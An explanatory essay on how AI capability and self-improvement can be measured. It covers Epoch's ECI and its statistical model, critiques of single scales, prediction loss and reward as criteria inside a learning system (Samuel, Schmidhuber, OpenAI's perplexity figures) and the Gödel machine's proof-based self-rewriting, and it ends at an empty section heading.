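The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known machine counterpart of IQ, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has to combine results from models tested on different benchmarks, since the benchmarks of 2023 are too easy for the models of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, solves this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. One of its aims was to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which could happen if AI systems took over AI research.

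The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
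- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data sets, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
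| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the scores. It can compare two models that share no benchmark if results from other models link their benchmarks. Epoch then fixes the scale with two reference models instead of a population, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

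Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. On any given benchmark, a five-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor, about 1.5 if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and 2.9 if it has ARC-AGI's. Where Astra would score 50%, Fable 5.2 would score about 60% on the first kind of benchmark and 74% on the second.

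Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a change that lets Epoch state how likely one model is to be more capable than another. For example, Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch counts it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to the influence of this choice. It probably matters because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. A model's other scores moderate the estimate, but the strongest models also have the most scores of 100%.

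### The no-free-lunch theorem

The case against a single scale can start from mathematics. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method beats any other when one averages over all possible problems. Their "no-free-lunch" theorem depends on five assumptions:

1. A problem is a table that gives a score to each of a finite number of candidate solutions.
2. Every possible table counts equally.
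3. Every method gets the same number of tries.
4. Trying the same candidate again doesn't count as a new try.
5. Only the scores that a method finds matter, and the computation it uses to choose its tries is free.

To see how the theorem works, suppose three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible tables of scores. One method always tries *a* and then *b*. Another tries *c* first and uses the result to decide whether to try *a* or *b* next. After two tries, each method has found a 1 in six of the eight tables. Using the first result doesn't help the second method because, when all tables count equally, the score of *c* carries no information about the scores of *a* and *b*.

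If the criterion is average performance over all such problems, every method has the same score and no change is an improvement. Anyone who ranks search methods therefore assumes that some problems matter more than others, even if they never state this.

### Partial orders and arbitrary units

Abilities may also differ in kind, as speed differs from weight. One system is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. This kind of ranking is called a partial order, and it can leave some pairs unranked. Even Astral Codex Ten accepts that there is no objective answer to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, or whether Mike Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger.

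The leading AI models include pairs of this kind. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on the software benchmarks it scored 164 to Fable's 167. These figures predate the November change of method, but they illustrate that the 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 is about their positions on the common scale. A programmer could still have good reason to prefer Fable.

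Even strongly correlated tests often rank people differently. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests correlates at 0.72, as the halves of the SAT do. Two tests will put two randomly chosen people in the same order about 76% of the time. With ten tests, one person will be ahead on all ten in only about 37% of pairs. A partial order would leave the other pairs unranked, even though the common factor is as strong as it was with two tests.

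In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues object to the common factor *g* itself, because they consider it tied to a human-centred idea of intelligence and prone to circular reasoning. An examiner can choose tests that seem to require intelligence, find that they correlate, and then call whatever they have in common "intelligence".

There is also a problem with the units. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the data can't establish this. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. One could just as well define a scale that doubles with every five points of ECI:

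*A* = 2^((*C* − 130)/5)

| Model | ECI | *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 446 |

On the ECI scale, the gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If ability is instead measured by a quantity *A* that doubles with every five ECI points, the later gain is about 29 times as large as the earlier one. If *B* is the benchmark's difficulty converted in the same way, the expected score becomes *A*^β / (*A*^β + *B*^β), where β = 5α / ln 2 and α is the benchmark's slope in the ECI model. This predicts the same score as the ECI model for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but the choice between them determines whether progress looks steady or explosive.

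Epoch acknowledges part of this, noting that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, but capability itself need not be linear in ECI either.

### Replies to the critics

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Nearly all the tables in Wolpert and Macready's average look like noise, with no pattern connecting one candidate's score to the next. Real problems have patterns. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a small change to a working bridge design usually gives another design that nearly works. A method that uses such patterns can do better on almost everything people want done, though it will do worse on problems that nobody will ever face.

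This reply is right, but it requires the examiner to know which problems the world contains, and a collection of benchmarks only roughly represents them. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. The statistical model then gives more weight to those that carry the most signal, so a steep benchmark can count for a lot because it separates models well, whether or not anyone needs the skill it tests. As with hand-set weights, a different mixture of benchmarks could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

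The argument for a single scale, despite the partial order, is that different abilities are correlated and the correlations have causes. Astral Codex Ten compares intelligence to strength, which would be a worthless concept if arm strength, grip strength and success in fights were unrelated. They go together because age, hormones and training affect all the muscles. Similarly, a larger neural network with more training data does better at a wide range of tasks. Many comparisons are therefore one-sided. Einstein surpasses a toddler at nearly every intellectual task, and GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains of the test by Hendrycks and his co-authors.

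A common factor also helps predict scores. An examiner can use a model's ECI to estimate its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, which would be impossible if abilities were unrelated. A partial order can't be used to make that estimate, or to decide whether a self-improving system should keep a change that raises its scores on nine tests and lowers its score on a tenth.

### Three cases where measures disagree

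Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a good test of whether one number can describe progress. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. For all three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML V2.

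Epoch suggests that WeirdML V2 may not have accelerated because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The three measures that did accelerate draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models heavily by reinforcement learning. If so, the common factor tracked the skills that developers were working on, and progress on other skills may have been slower.

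Another possibility is that the tests changed. If examiners added many reasoning benchmarks just as reasoning models arrived, the scale would have given more weight to what those models do best. The WeirdML result is also weaker than it looks, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected. The result is a reason not to assume that the acceleration is general, but it doesn't show that abilities are diverging.

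Even tests of a single skill can rank models differently. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving agents, describe two coding benchmarks from 2026 that were meant to separate GPT-5.5 from its Claude rivals, which had scored nearly the same on older benchmarks. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which uses rewritten tasks so that a model can't rely on memorised solutions. Claude does better on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project could merge the code as well as whether it passes the tests. Iacob and colleagues conclude that which model is better depends on which benchmark one considers superior.

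They give no scores, so the reversal could be partly due to chance, which is likely when two models are nearly tied. But the benchmarks also test different abilities. Code can solve a new problem correctly and still be too messy to maintain. Replacing a general index with a "coding" index would not solve the problem, because the same conflict between abilities exists within coding.

A single scale is hardest to defend when a newer model does worse than its predecessor. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues base their tests on algorithmic information, the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity. Models have to predict the next digits of increasingly complex sequences, or write a formula or program that reproduces them. The researchers estimate the complexity of short sequences from the results of running a very large number of small programs. The leading language models outperformed most others on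 several tasks, but their latest versions "often regress".

Some reversals are consistent with a single scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, suppose scores vary randomly by about 10 percentage points, which is typical of the values Epoch AI assumes before looking at the data. A model 3 ECI points above its predecessor would then score lower about 30% of the time. The chance would fall below 1% if the gap were 14 points, which Epoch AI gives as a year's progress for the best reasoning models. Frequent reversals between models that far apart would suggest that the tests measure something the common factor doesn't capture.

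Newer models' lower scores need not reflect a decline in general intelligence, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret them that way. They classify a program that simply prints the required sequence as a trivial solution because it finds no pattern. A newer model that prefers the safest correct answer could therefore score worse without having lost the ability to find patterns. The results are better evidence that progress is uneven than that newer models are less intelligent.

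### Reading one number for one system

The correlations behind *g* and the ECI come from comparing different people or different models, so they don't show that raising one ability in a particular system will raise the others. Grip strength and leg strength are correlated across a population, but squeezing a hand gripper every day won't strengthen anyone's legs. Models released a year apart usually differ in size, data and training, all of which affect many abilities at once, whereas an edit that a self-improving system makes to itself may affect only one ability.

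Suppose a system takes ten tests before and after a change. Its average rises by 1 point whether it gains 10 points on only one test or 1 point on all ten. A gain on only one test suggests that the system learned a narrow skill, while a gain on all ten suggests a broader improvement, but the two can be distinguished only by looking at the separate scores. Practice can produce a similarly narrow gain in people, raising an IQ score without a matching gain in general ability.

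The index is also too coarse for small changes. Under the earlier method, Epoch AI gave three successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro the following scores:

| Version | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| May 2025 | 143.0 | 139.6 to 145.8 |
| June 2025 | 145.8 | 144.1 to 147.6 |

The middle version may have been slightly worse, or all three may have been equally capable. One edit among hundreds would usually have an even smaller effect. Detecting it requires comparing results task by task, which the ECI doesn't allow because it reduces each benchmark to a single score.

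Even the old version's score can change while the system stays the same, because Epoch re-estimates every model when new results arrive. Lee put Fable 5.1 at 164, but its score was 166 when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared it with Gemini 4 Argon in October. The "before" and "after" scores therefore have to come from the same edition of the index, since comparing different editions could show a two-point gain in an unchanged system.

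With that precaution, a rise of 10 or 20 points is strong evidence that a system has improved at most of what the benchmarks cover. The system may still have become worse at a particular ability, so an examiner who can't accept a loss in some ability needs to test that ability separately.

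## Prediction and reward as criteria inside a learning system

A learning system may make millions of small adjustments between benchmark tests, and it needs a built-in measure of improvement to choose among them.

The main argument for building the criterion into the system is that it provides many more scores than an external test. A system that tries to predict what it will observe next gets a score from every observation, without anyone writing questions or marking answers, and the scores continue as long as new observations arrive. There are enough of them to detect changes too small for an ordinary test to register. Suppose a change raises a system's accuracy from 60% to 60.5%. For that gain to be twice its standard error, an examiner would have to put about 77,000 questions to each version. A system that predicts every word of a text gets that many scores from one short novel.

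### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early system with a criterion of this kind. The program looked a few moves ahead and used a weighted sum of terms, such as mobility and control of the centre, to score the positions it might reach. It calculated which of these positions the game would reach if the opponent always chose the move that was worst for the program, and assigned that position's score to the current one.

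A win or a loss comes only once per game, and Samuel wanted a correction after every move. The difficulty was that the only measure available in mid-game was the scoring formula that the learning was supposed to improve. His way out was that the quality of the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. (If it could look all the way to the end of the game, it would hardly need a formula.) He therefore treated the looked-ahead score as the better estimate and adjusted the direct score towards it:

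1. Score the current position directly and save the result.
2. On the next turn, compute the looked-ahead score.
3. Subtract the saved score from the new one. Samuel called the difference "delta".
4. If delta is positive, the first score was too low, so give more weight to the terms that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. If delta is negative, do the reverse.

For example, suppose mobility added 5 to the saved score and control of the centre took away 2, for a total of 3. If the looked-ahead score is 7, delta is 4, and the program should give more weight to mobility and less to control of the centre. The program made these corrections gradually, based on a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of delta. It used 16 of 38 available terms at a time and kept replacing the ones with the weakest correlations.

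A formula can make the two scores agree and still play badly. If it gave every position the same score, agreement would be perfect but the formula would be useless for choosing moves. A formula could also learn to consistently favor losing positions. Samuel kept the program from changing one term, the piece advantage. He computed it separately and fixed its sign himself. With the sign reversed, he explained, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving pieces away. He regarded the term as part of the instructions that define the task.

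The fixed term also tied the learned terms to events on the board. A capture changes the piece advantage whatever the other weights are, and Samuel doubled the corrections when the piece advantage had changed. Piece advantage is still a proxy, since a player wins by leaving the opponent unable to move, but the program could seldom search far enough ahead to find a win.

Samuel used game results as well as delta. In self-play, a learning version called Alpha played against Beta, which kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received its formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and usually after three of these the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero to get it out of a dead end. Delta therefore determined the direction of each small change, while game results determined which versions were kept. Samuel also tested the program externally. He switched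 the learning off and compared Alpha's choices with the moves that masters recommended in published games, or he let people play against it.

He found that changing a criterion while it is in use can make learning unstable. In early experiments, the program saved a score, corrected its scoring formula, and then compared the saved score with one from the corrected formula. The learning oscillated, as an electrical circuit does when its feedback is delayed. Recomputing the saved score with the corrected formula before the comparison solved the problem.

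Samuel's checkers program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reports much stronger play, though masters still beat the program. Samuel later wrote in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), that the method of adjusting weights had soon reached a plateau, and that its success was "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit. Even players below master level had found weaknesses in the later version and led it into positions where it played very badly. Self-play might never expose these weaknesses, because an opponent using the same formula is not especially likely to steer the game into such positions.

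### Prediction as a general criterion

Samuel had to supply the goal because his program compared its scores only with its own later scores. A system that predicts observations has a firmer check, since what happens next doesn't depend on the formula the system used to predict it. Prediction also works without a game, on any data that arrives in sequence, including text, video and sensor readings.

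The usual score is the "loss". If a system gave probability *p* to what then happened, its loss is

loss = −log₂ *p* bits

The loss is 2 bits if the system assigned the actual outcome a probability of one quarter, 1 bit if it assigned one half, and zero if it was certain of that outcome. If it assigned a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Exaggerated confidence raises the average loss. If a bent coin lands heads 75% of the time, a system that assigns heads a probability of 75% loses 0.81 bits per toss on average, while one that assigns 99% loses 1.67.

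Better prediction also means better compression. Suppose a message uses four letters, and the predictor gives A a probability of one half, B one quarter, and C and D one eighth each. A sender can write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each letter ends. Each letter takes exactly as many bits as its loss. If the predictor's probabilities are right, the average is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 for a code that uses the same number of bits for every letter. Probabilities are rarely all powers of one half, but arithmetic coding can still bring the length of the whole message to within about two bits of the total loss.

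The receiver needs the same predictor, so a predictor that contained the whole text would shrink the message to nothing. To close this loophole, one can add the length of the predictor to the length of the message, or measure the loss only on material that the predictor has not yet learned from.

Loss is also sensitive to small changes. If a change saves an average of 0.01 bits per word, with a standard deviation of about half a bit, then the average saving over 10,000 independent words is two standard errors above zero. Neighbouring words in real text aren't independent, so the system would need more of them, but text is easy to obtain.

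The argument that prediction amounts to intelligence is based on what a system must know to predict well. To encode the answer in the sentence "37 times 43 is 1591", a system that knows only that the answer has four digits needs about 13 bits, while a system that can multiply needs almost none. A system that can follow a proof will predict its next line better than one that only knows how proofs tend to sound. Text records the results of nearly everything people do with their minds, so lowering prediction loss far enough should require something like the abilities that produced the text.

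In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that trained GPT-4.5 thought of its work in the same way and preferred loss to task-based benchmarks as its main measure.

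The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but it doesn't establish which abilities an imperfect one will gain from a further reduction in loss. A system can also lower its loss by learning spelling, house style or the names of popular software packages.

### Kazachenko's proposal

Kazachenko's *Cognitive Algorithm* (2024) applies the idea of compression at a lower level, to the comparison of single pixels. Kazachenko, who runs an open project to design a general learning algorithm, defines general intelligence as the ability to predict from earlier or neighbouring input, and he counts planning as predicting oneself. Since a system can predict only by finding patterns, he seeks to define patterns exactly, and does so by measuring the compression they allow.

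Suppose two inputs have the values 9 and 7. Subtracting one from the other gives a "match" of 7, the smaller value, and a "miss" of 2, the difference. The match is the reduction in the amount recorded when 2 replaces 9. For images, Kazachenko instead measures match by how far the variation falls below its average, because a bright object is no more stable than a dark one. The algorithm groups neighbouring pixels that match better than average, then compares the groups in the same way, and continues to higher levels without a fixed limit. Higher levels send back only settings, such as the threshold for an above-average match.

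He contrasts this with neural networks, which learn by reducing their error against a particular target. In his scheme, a pattern's value depends on how well it matches all past input.

Kazachenko expects each level of the finished program to generate the operations of the next, so he holds that "testing before it is complete is useless" and that the core design has to come from theory. He has a point about task tests, because a program that can only group pixels will fail any reasoning test, and we would learn nothing from that failure about the levels still to be written.

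But his own criterion doesn't need a finished system. The first level turns an image into groups of pixels, so one could already count the bits needed to store the image as groups and compare the total with the size of an ordinary lossless image file. A good result would be real evidence for the proposal. A poor result might not refute it, since the groups could add bits at first and save them at higher levels. Without such tests, the proposal loses the main advantage of a built-in criterion, which is that it provides scores from the first observation.

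### Routine symbols and deciding ones

Total prediction loss counts every saved bit equally, wherever in the text it is saved. Suppose a text has 1,000 symbols, of which 990 are routine and 10 decide whether the answer in it is correct. One change to the system saves 0.01 bits on each routine symbol, or 9.9 bits in total. Another saves 0.9 bits on each deciding symbol, or 9 bits in total. If the system can keep only one change and chooses by total loss, it will keep the first, whereas an examiner who marks the answer would choose the second.

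The examiner would also see a much bigger difference. Saving 0.9 bits multiplies a symbol's probability by 1.87, so if the system used to give each deciding symbol a probability of 0.4, it now gives it about 0.75. When the system writes the text itself by sampling from these probabilities, its chance of getting all ten deciding symbols right rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 19. The change that reduces total loss more would raise the probability of a routine symbol from 0.9 to 0.906 and leave the answer as unreliable as before.

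A system with room for both improvements would eventually make both, and a larger model with more data usually gets better at predicting both routine and deciding symbols. The conflict is sharper for a system of fixed size, or for one that edits itself in small steps and has to choose which step to take.

Giving extra weight to the symbols that decide the result would solve the problem, but someone would have to identify them. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding correct results. A language model writes whole solutions, a checker grades them, and training makes the choices that led to correct solutions more likely. Routine symbols then count only as far as they affect the result.

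However, rewards carry little information. If a solution of 10,000 symbols receives only a pass or a fail, the model learns at most 1 bit from it, a limit Turing noted for teaching by reward and punishment. Predicting the same text would give the model a score for each symbol. Leading developers therefore use both prediction and reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that a model first goes through "pretraining" on prediction, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

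### Systems that choose their own input

A robot that can turn its camera controls some of what it sees, whereas a language model doesn't choose what it reads during pretraining. This control creates two problems for prediction as a criterion. If the robot keeps whatever behaviour lowers its prediction loss, it can end up facing a blank wall, where its predictions are always correct. If its designer rewards surprise instead, it can end up staring at the static on an untuned television, which stays unpredictable.

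In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who later designed the Gödel machine, proposed to remedy this by rewarding the system for the rate at which its predictions improve. The table illustrates this with a system that spends an hour on each of four sources. Loss is measured in bits per symbol.

| Source | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
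| Tosses of a fair coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unfamiliar melody | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cipher that is still too hard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose a learning system can watch a blank wall, a series of coin flips, a cipher that is still too hard for it, or a melody it can learn. A system that seeks low prediction loss watches the wall, which is easy to predict. One that seeks high loss may watch either the coin flips or the cipher, because it can't distinguish what is random from what it hasn't yet learned to predict. A system rewarded for improving its predictions watches the melody until it has learned it, then moves on because there is no more improvement to reward. It may return to the cipher later, when it has learned enough to make progress.

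The system has to measure both losses on the same observations. Otherwise it could watch the coin for an hour, turn to the wall, and appear to have improved by a full bit per symbol. Schmidhuber's later versions handle this by encoding the system's whole history twice, with the old predictor and with the new one, and rewarding the system for the number of bits the new one saves. The system can't gain net reward by forgetting things and relearning them, because it loses as much reward when it forgets as it gains when it relearns.

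The rule still has loopholes. If the system records 1,000 coin tosses and replays them, memorising the list saves 1,000 bits, although the system has learned nothing that applies to the next toss. The rule therefore has to count the memory the list takes up against that saving. The rule also doesn't distinguish trivial knowledge from important knowledge, so learning a thousand forgettable melodies can bring as much reward as learning some physics.

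Schmidhuber's reward measures how much a system improves, not how well it performs, and a beginner improves faster than an expert. The reward is a good rule for deciding what to study next, but a designer who wants to know which of two systems is better still has to compare their losses on the same material or give them a test.

### Pretraining loss beside external scores

Language models offer the best chance to check how closely loss follows ability, because the same models have been scored on both. In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's codebase that the models had not trained on. He calls the measure "perplexity", which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss, so a loss of 1 bit corresponds to a perplexity of 2. The published figures are actually losses, because they are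 logarithms of perplexity.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, puts GPT-3.5's prediction loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. It reports that a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses are measured in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the next token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

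In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times.

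The slow average rate of improvement before 2026 includes a plateau after GPT-4. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as it would in three and a half years at the average rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

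External scores rose a great deal over those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example: o3 has a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o has 127, although their loss after pretraining was about the same. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after OpenAI measures the loss. Scores kept rising to the end of the plateau, with OpenAI's best model going from 150 in August 2025 to 155 in December on Epoch AI's index, the ECI.

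The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models to April 2024, nearly two years before the acceleration in loss. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. He suspects this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the largest change of pace in the external scores came from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

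Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of models' improvement loss does not capture. He predicted the ECI of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. Together, these explain 90% of the variation in ECI. Among models with equal loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open models.

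So loss is informative about these models, but it leaves out about half of their progress. The estimate comes from a small sample, and Ivanov isn't sure it applies to the leading closed models. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, from training methods to which benchmarks developers cared about.

### What would count as disagreement

Almost every measure of AI has improved since 2022, so two measures that both improve only weakly confirm each other. Whether GPT-4o and o3 show a disagreement depends on what loss is meant to measure. Loss rates the two models as equal, which may be right for the quality of their pretraining, but as a measure of the finished models' intelligence it misses a gap of 22 points.

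The events of 2026 are a harder test. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break to match the one in loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers the methods behind METR's index. The ECI's arbitrary units can't easily explain the lack of a break in the ECI. If the ECI depended smoothly on loss alone, then whenever loss began to fall seven times as fast, the ECI would start rising about seven times as fast, whatever its units.

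The ECI could depend on both loss and later training. Suppose better pretraining had been producing a share *s* of the growth in the ECI. If this part became seven times as fast and the rest continued as before, total growth would be (1 − *s*) + 7*s* times its earlier rate.

| Share of growth from pretraining before 2026 | Growth afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
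| 50% | 4 times |

In Epoch's trend, the best models gain 16.6 points a year. A share of 5% would have brought fewer than 4 extra points in the nine months after February 2026, which would be hard to see when the 90% interval for a single model can be 6 points wide. A share of 50% would have brought about 37 extra points, which would have been obvious. A small share is plausible because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat for years, and if the share was small, the lack of a break in the trend is only mildly surprising.

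METR's researchers have suggested another reason, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work on a problem, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write at length. If this is right, scores taken under a tight cap on output should show more of the 2026 acceleration.

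The break in loss may mean less than it seems to. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the results of two years of ordinary research appeared all at once when it succeeded. The sevenfold figure would then reflect catching up and be of little use for predicting the future pace.

The measurement also has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that the held-out data set is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 240 units, its loss per token is 0.80 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens and 1.00 if it splits it into 240. A switch to longer tokens could therefore hide an improvement and make the plateau look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that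 newer models train more heavily on code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov got much the same result from web pages as from code, which is evidence against this objection, at least for open models.

None of these comparisons holds the later training fixed. A fairer test would give several base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and the same limit on output, then compare them on tasks not used in their training. If the models with lower loss then did worse across a broad range of tasks, loss would have failed as a measure of pretraining as well.

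## Accepting only changes proved to be improvements

Falling prediction loss and won games are evidence that a change has helped, but either can mislead. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine with a much stricter criterion. It may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

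### How the Gödel machine decides

The machine runs two programs in parallel. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both.

Its designer first has to supply a utility function. In the standard version, utility at any moment is the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

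*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *T* is the time at which the machine stops running, and E is the average over the machine's uncertainty about its environment. A designer could instead choose the worst-case reward or the reward per hour.

The designer also writes the axioms from which every proof starts. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory;
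- which inputs count as rewards, and what computation and physical actions cost;
- what the designer knows about how the environment responds;
- the rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation;
- the program that is in memory at the start;
- the utility function.

Under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever the input to two particular bits of memory is "11". A program can contain a full description of itself, as shown by the familiar exercise of writing a program that prints its own code.

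The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, rather than trying out proofs one by one. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in memory, so it can't add an invalid step. The searcher works in rounds, each twice as long as the last, and divides the time in each round among the techniques according to probabilities fixed in advance, which are lower for longer techniques.

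Schmidhuber proves that this search is slower than the fastest suitable technique by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search doesn't run its first step until a round lasts 10²⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that round would take about 3,000 years. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher too, but it first has to find a useful proof with the slow searcher.

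The search succeeds when it proves a "target theorem" of the form

*u*(switch to the new program at time *t*) > *u*(keep running the current program at time *t*)

If time *t* hasn't passed, the machine waits until then and switches to the new program. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility, only to prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the machine's total reward turns out to be.

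### What "globally optimal" means

The right-hand side of the target theorem includes everything the current program would do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a machine earns 10 units of reward an hour and has 100 hours left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 12 units an hour but would delete the proof searcher. Switching would bring 1,200 units, more than the 1,000 it would earn if it never changed. But if the searcher would find a program that earns 15 units an hour five hours from now, keeping the current program until then would bring 5 × 10 + 95 × 15 = 1,475 units. The target theorem is then false, and the machine doesn't switch. If the rewrite kept the searcher, it would bring 5 × 12 + 95 × 15 = 1,485 units, and the machine could accept it.

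Schmidhuber calls an accepted change "globally optimal" in the sense that making it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce later. This follows almost immediately from the form of the target theorem. The new program may still not be the best possible, because the searcher might never reach a better one, or the axioms might be too weak to prove its advantage.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes they are consistent, but they must also be true for the proofs to be useful. A machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

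The strict inequality can also make the machine put off a rewrite forever. If the rewrite would be just as good an hour later, the machine can't prove that switching now is better. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement. Schmidhuber's alternative target theorem, which uses ≥ instead of >, would let the machine switch at once. In most tasks, waiting loses some reward anyway, so the problem should be rare.

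### Where the utility function comes from

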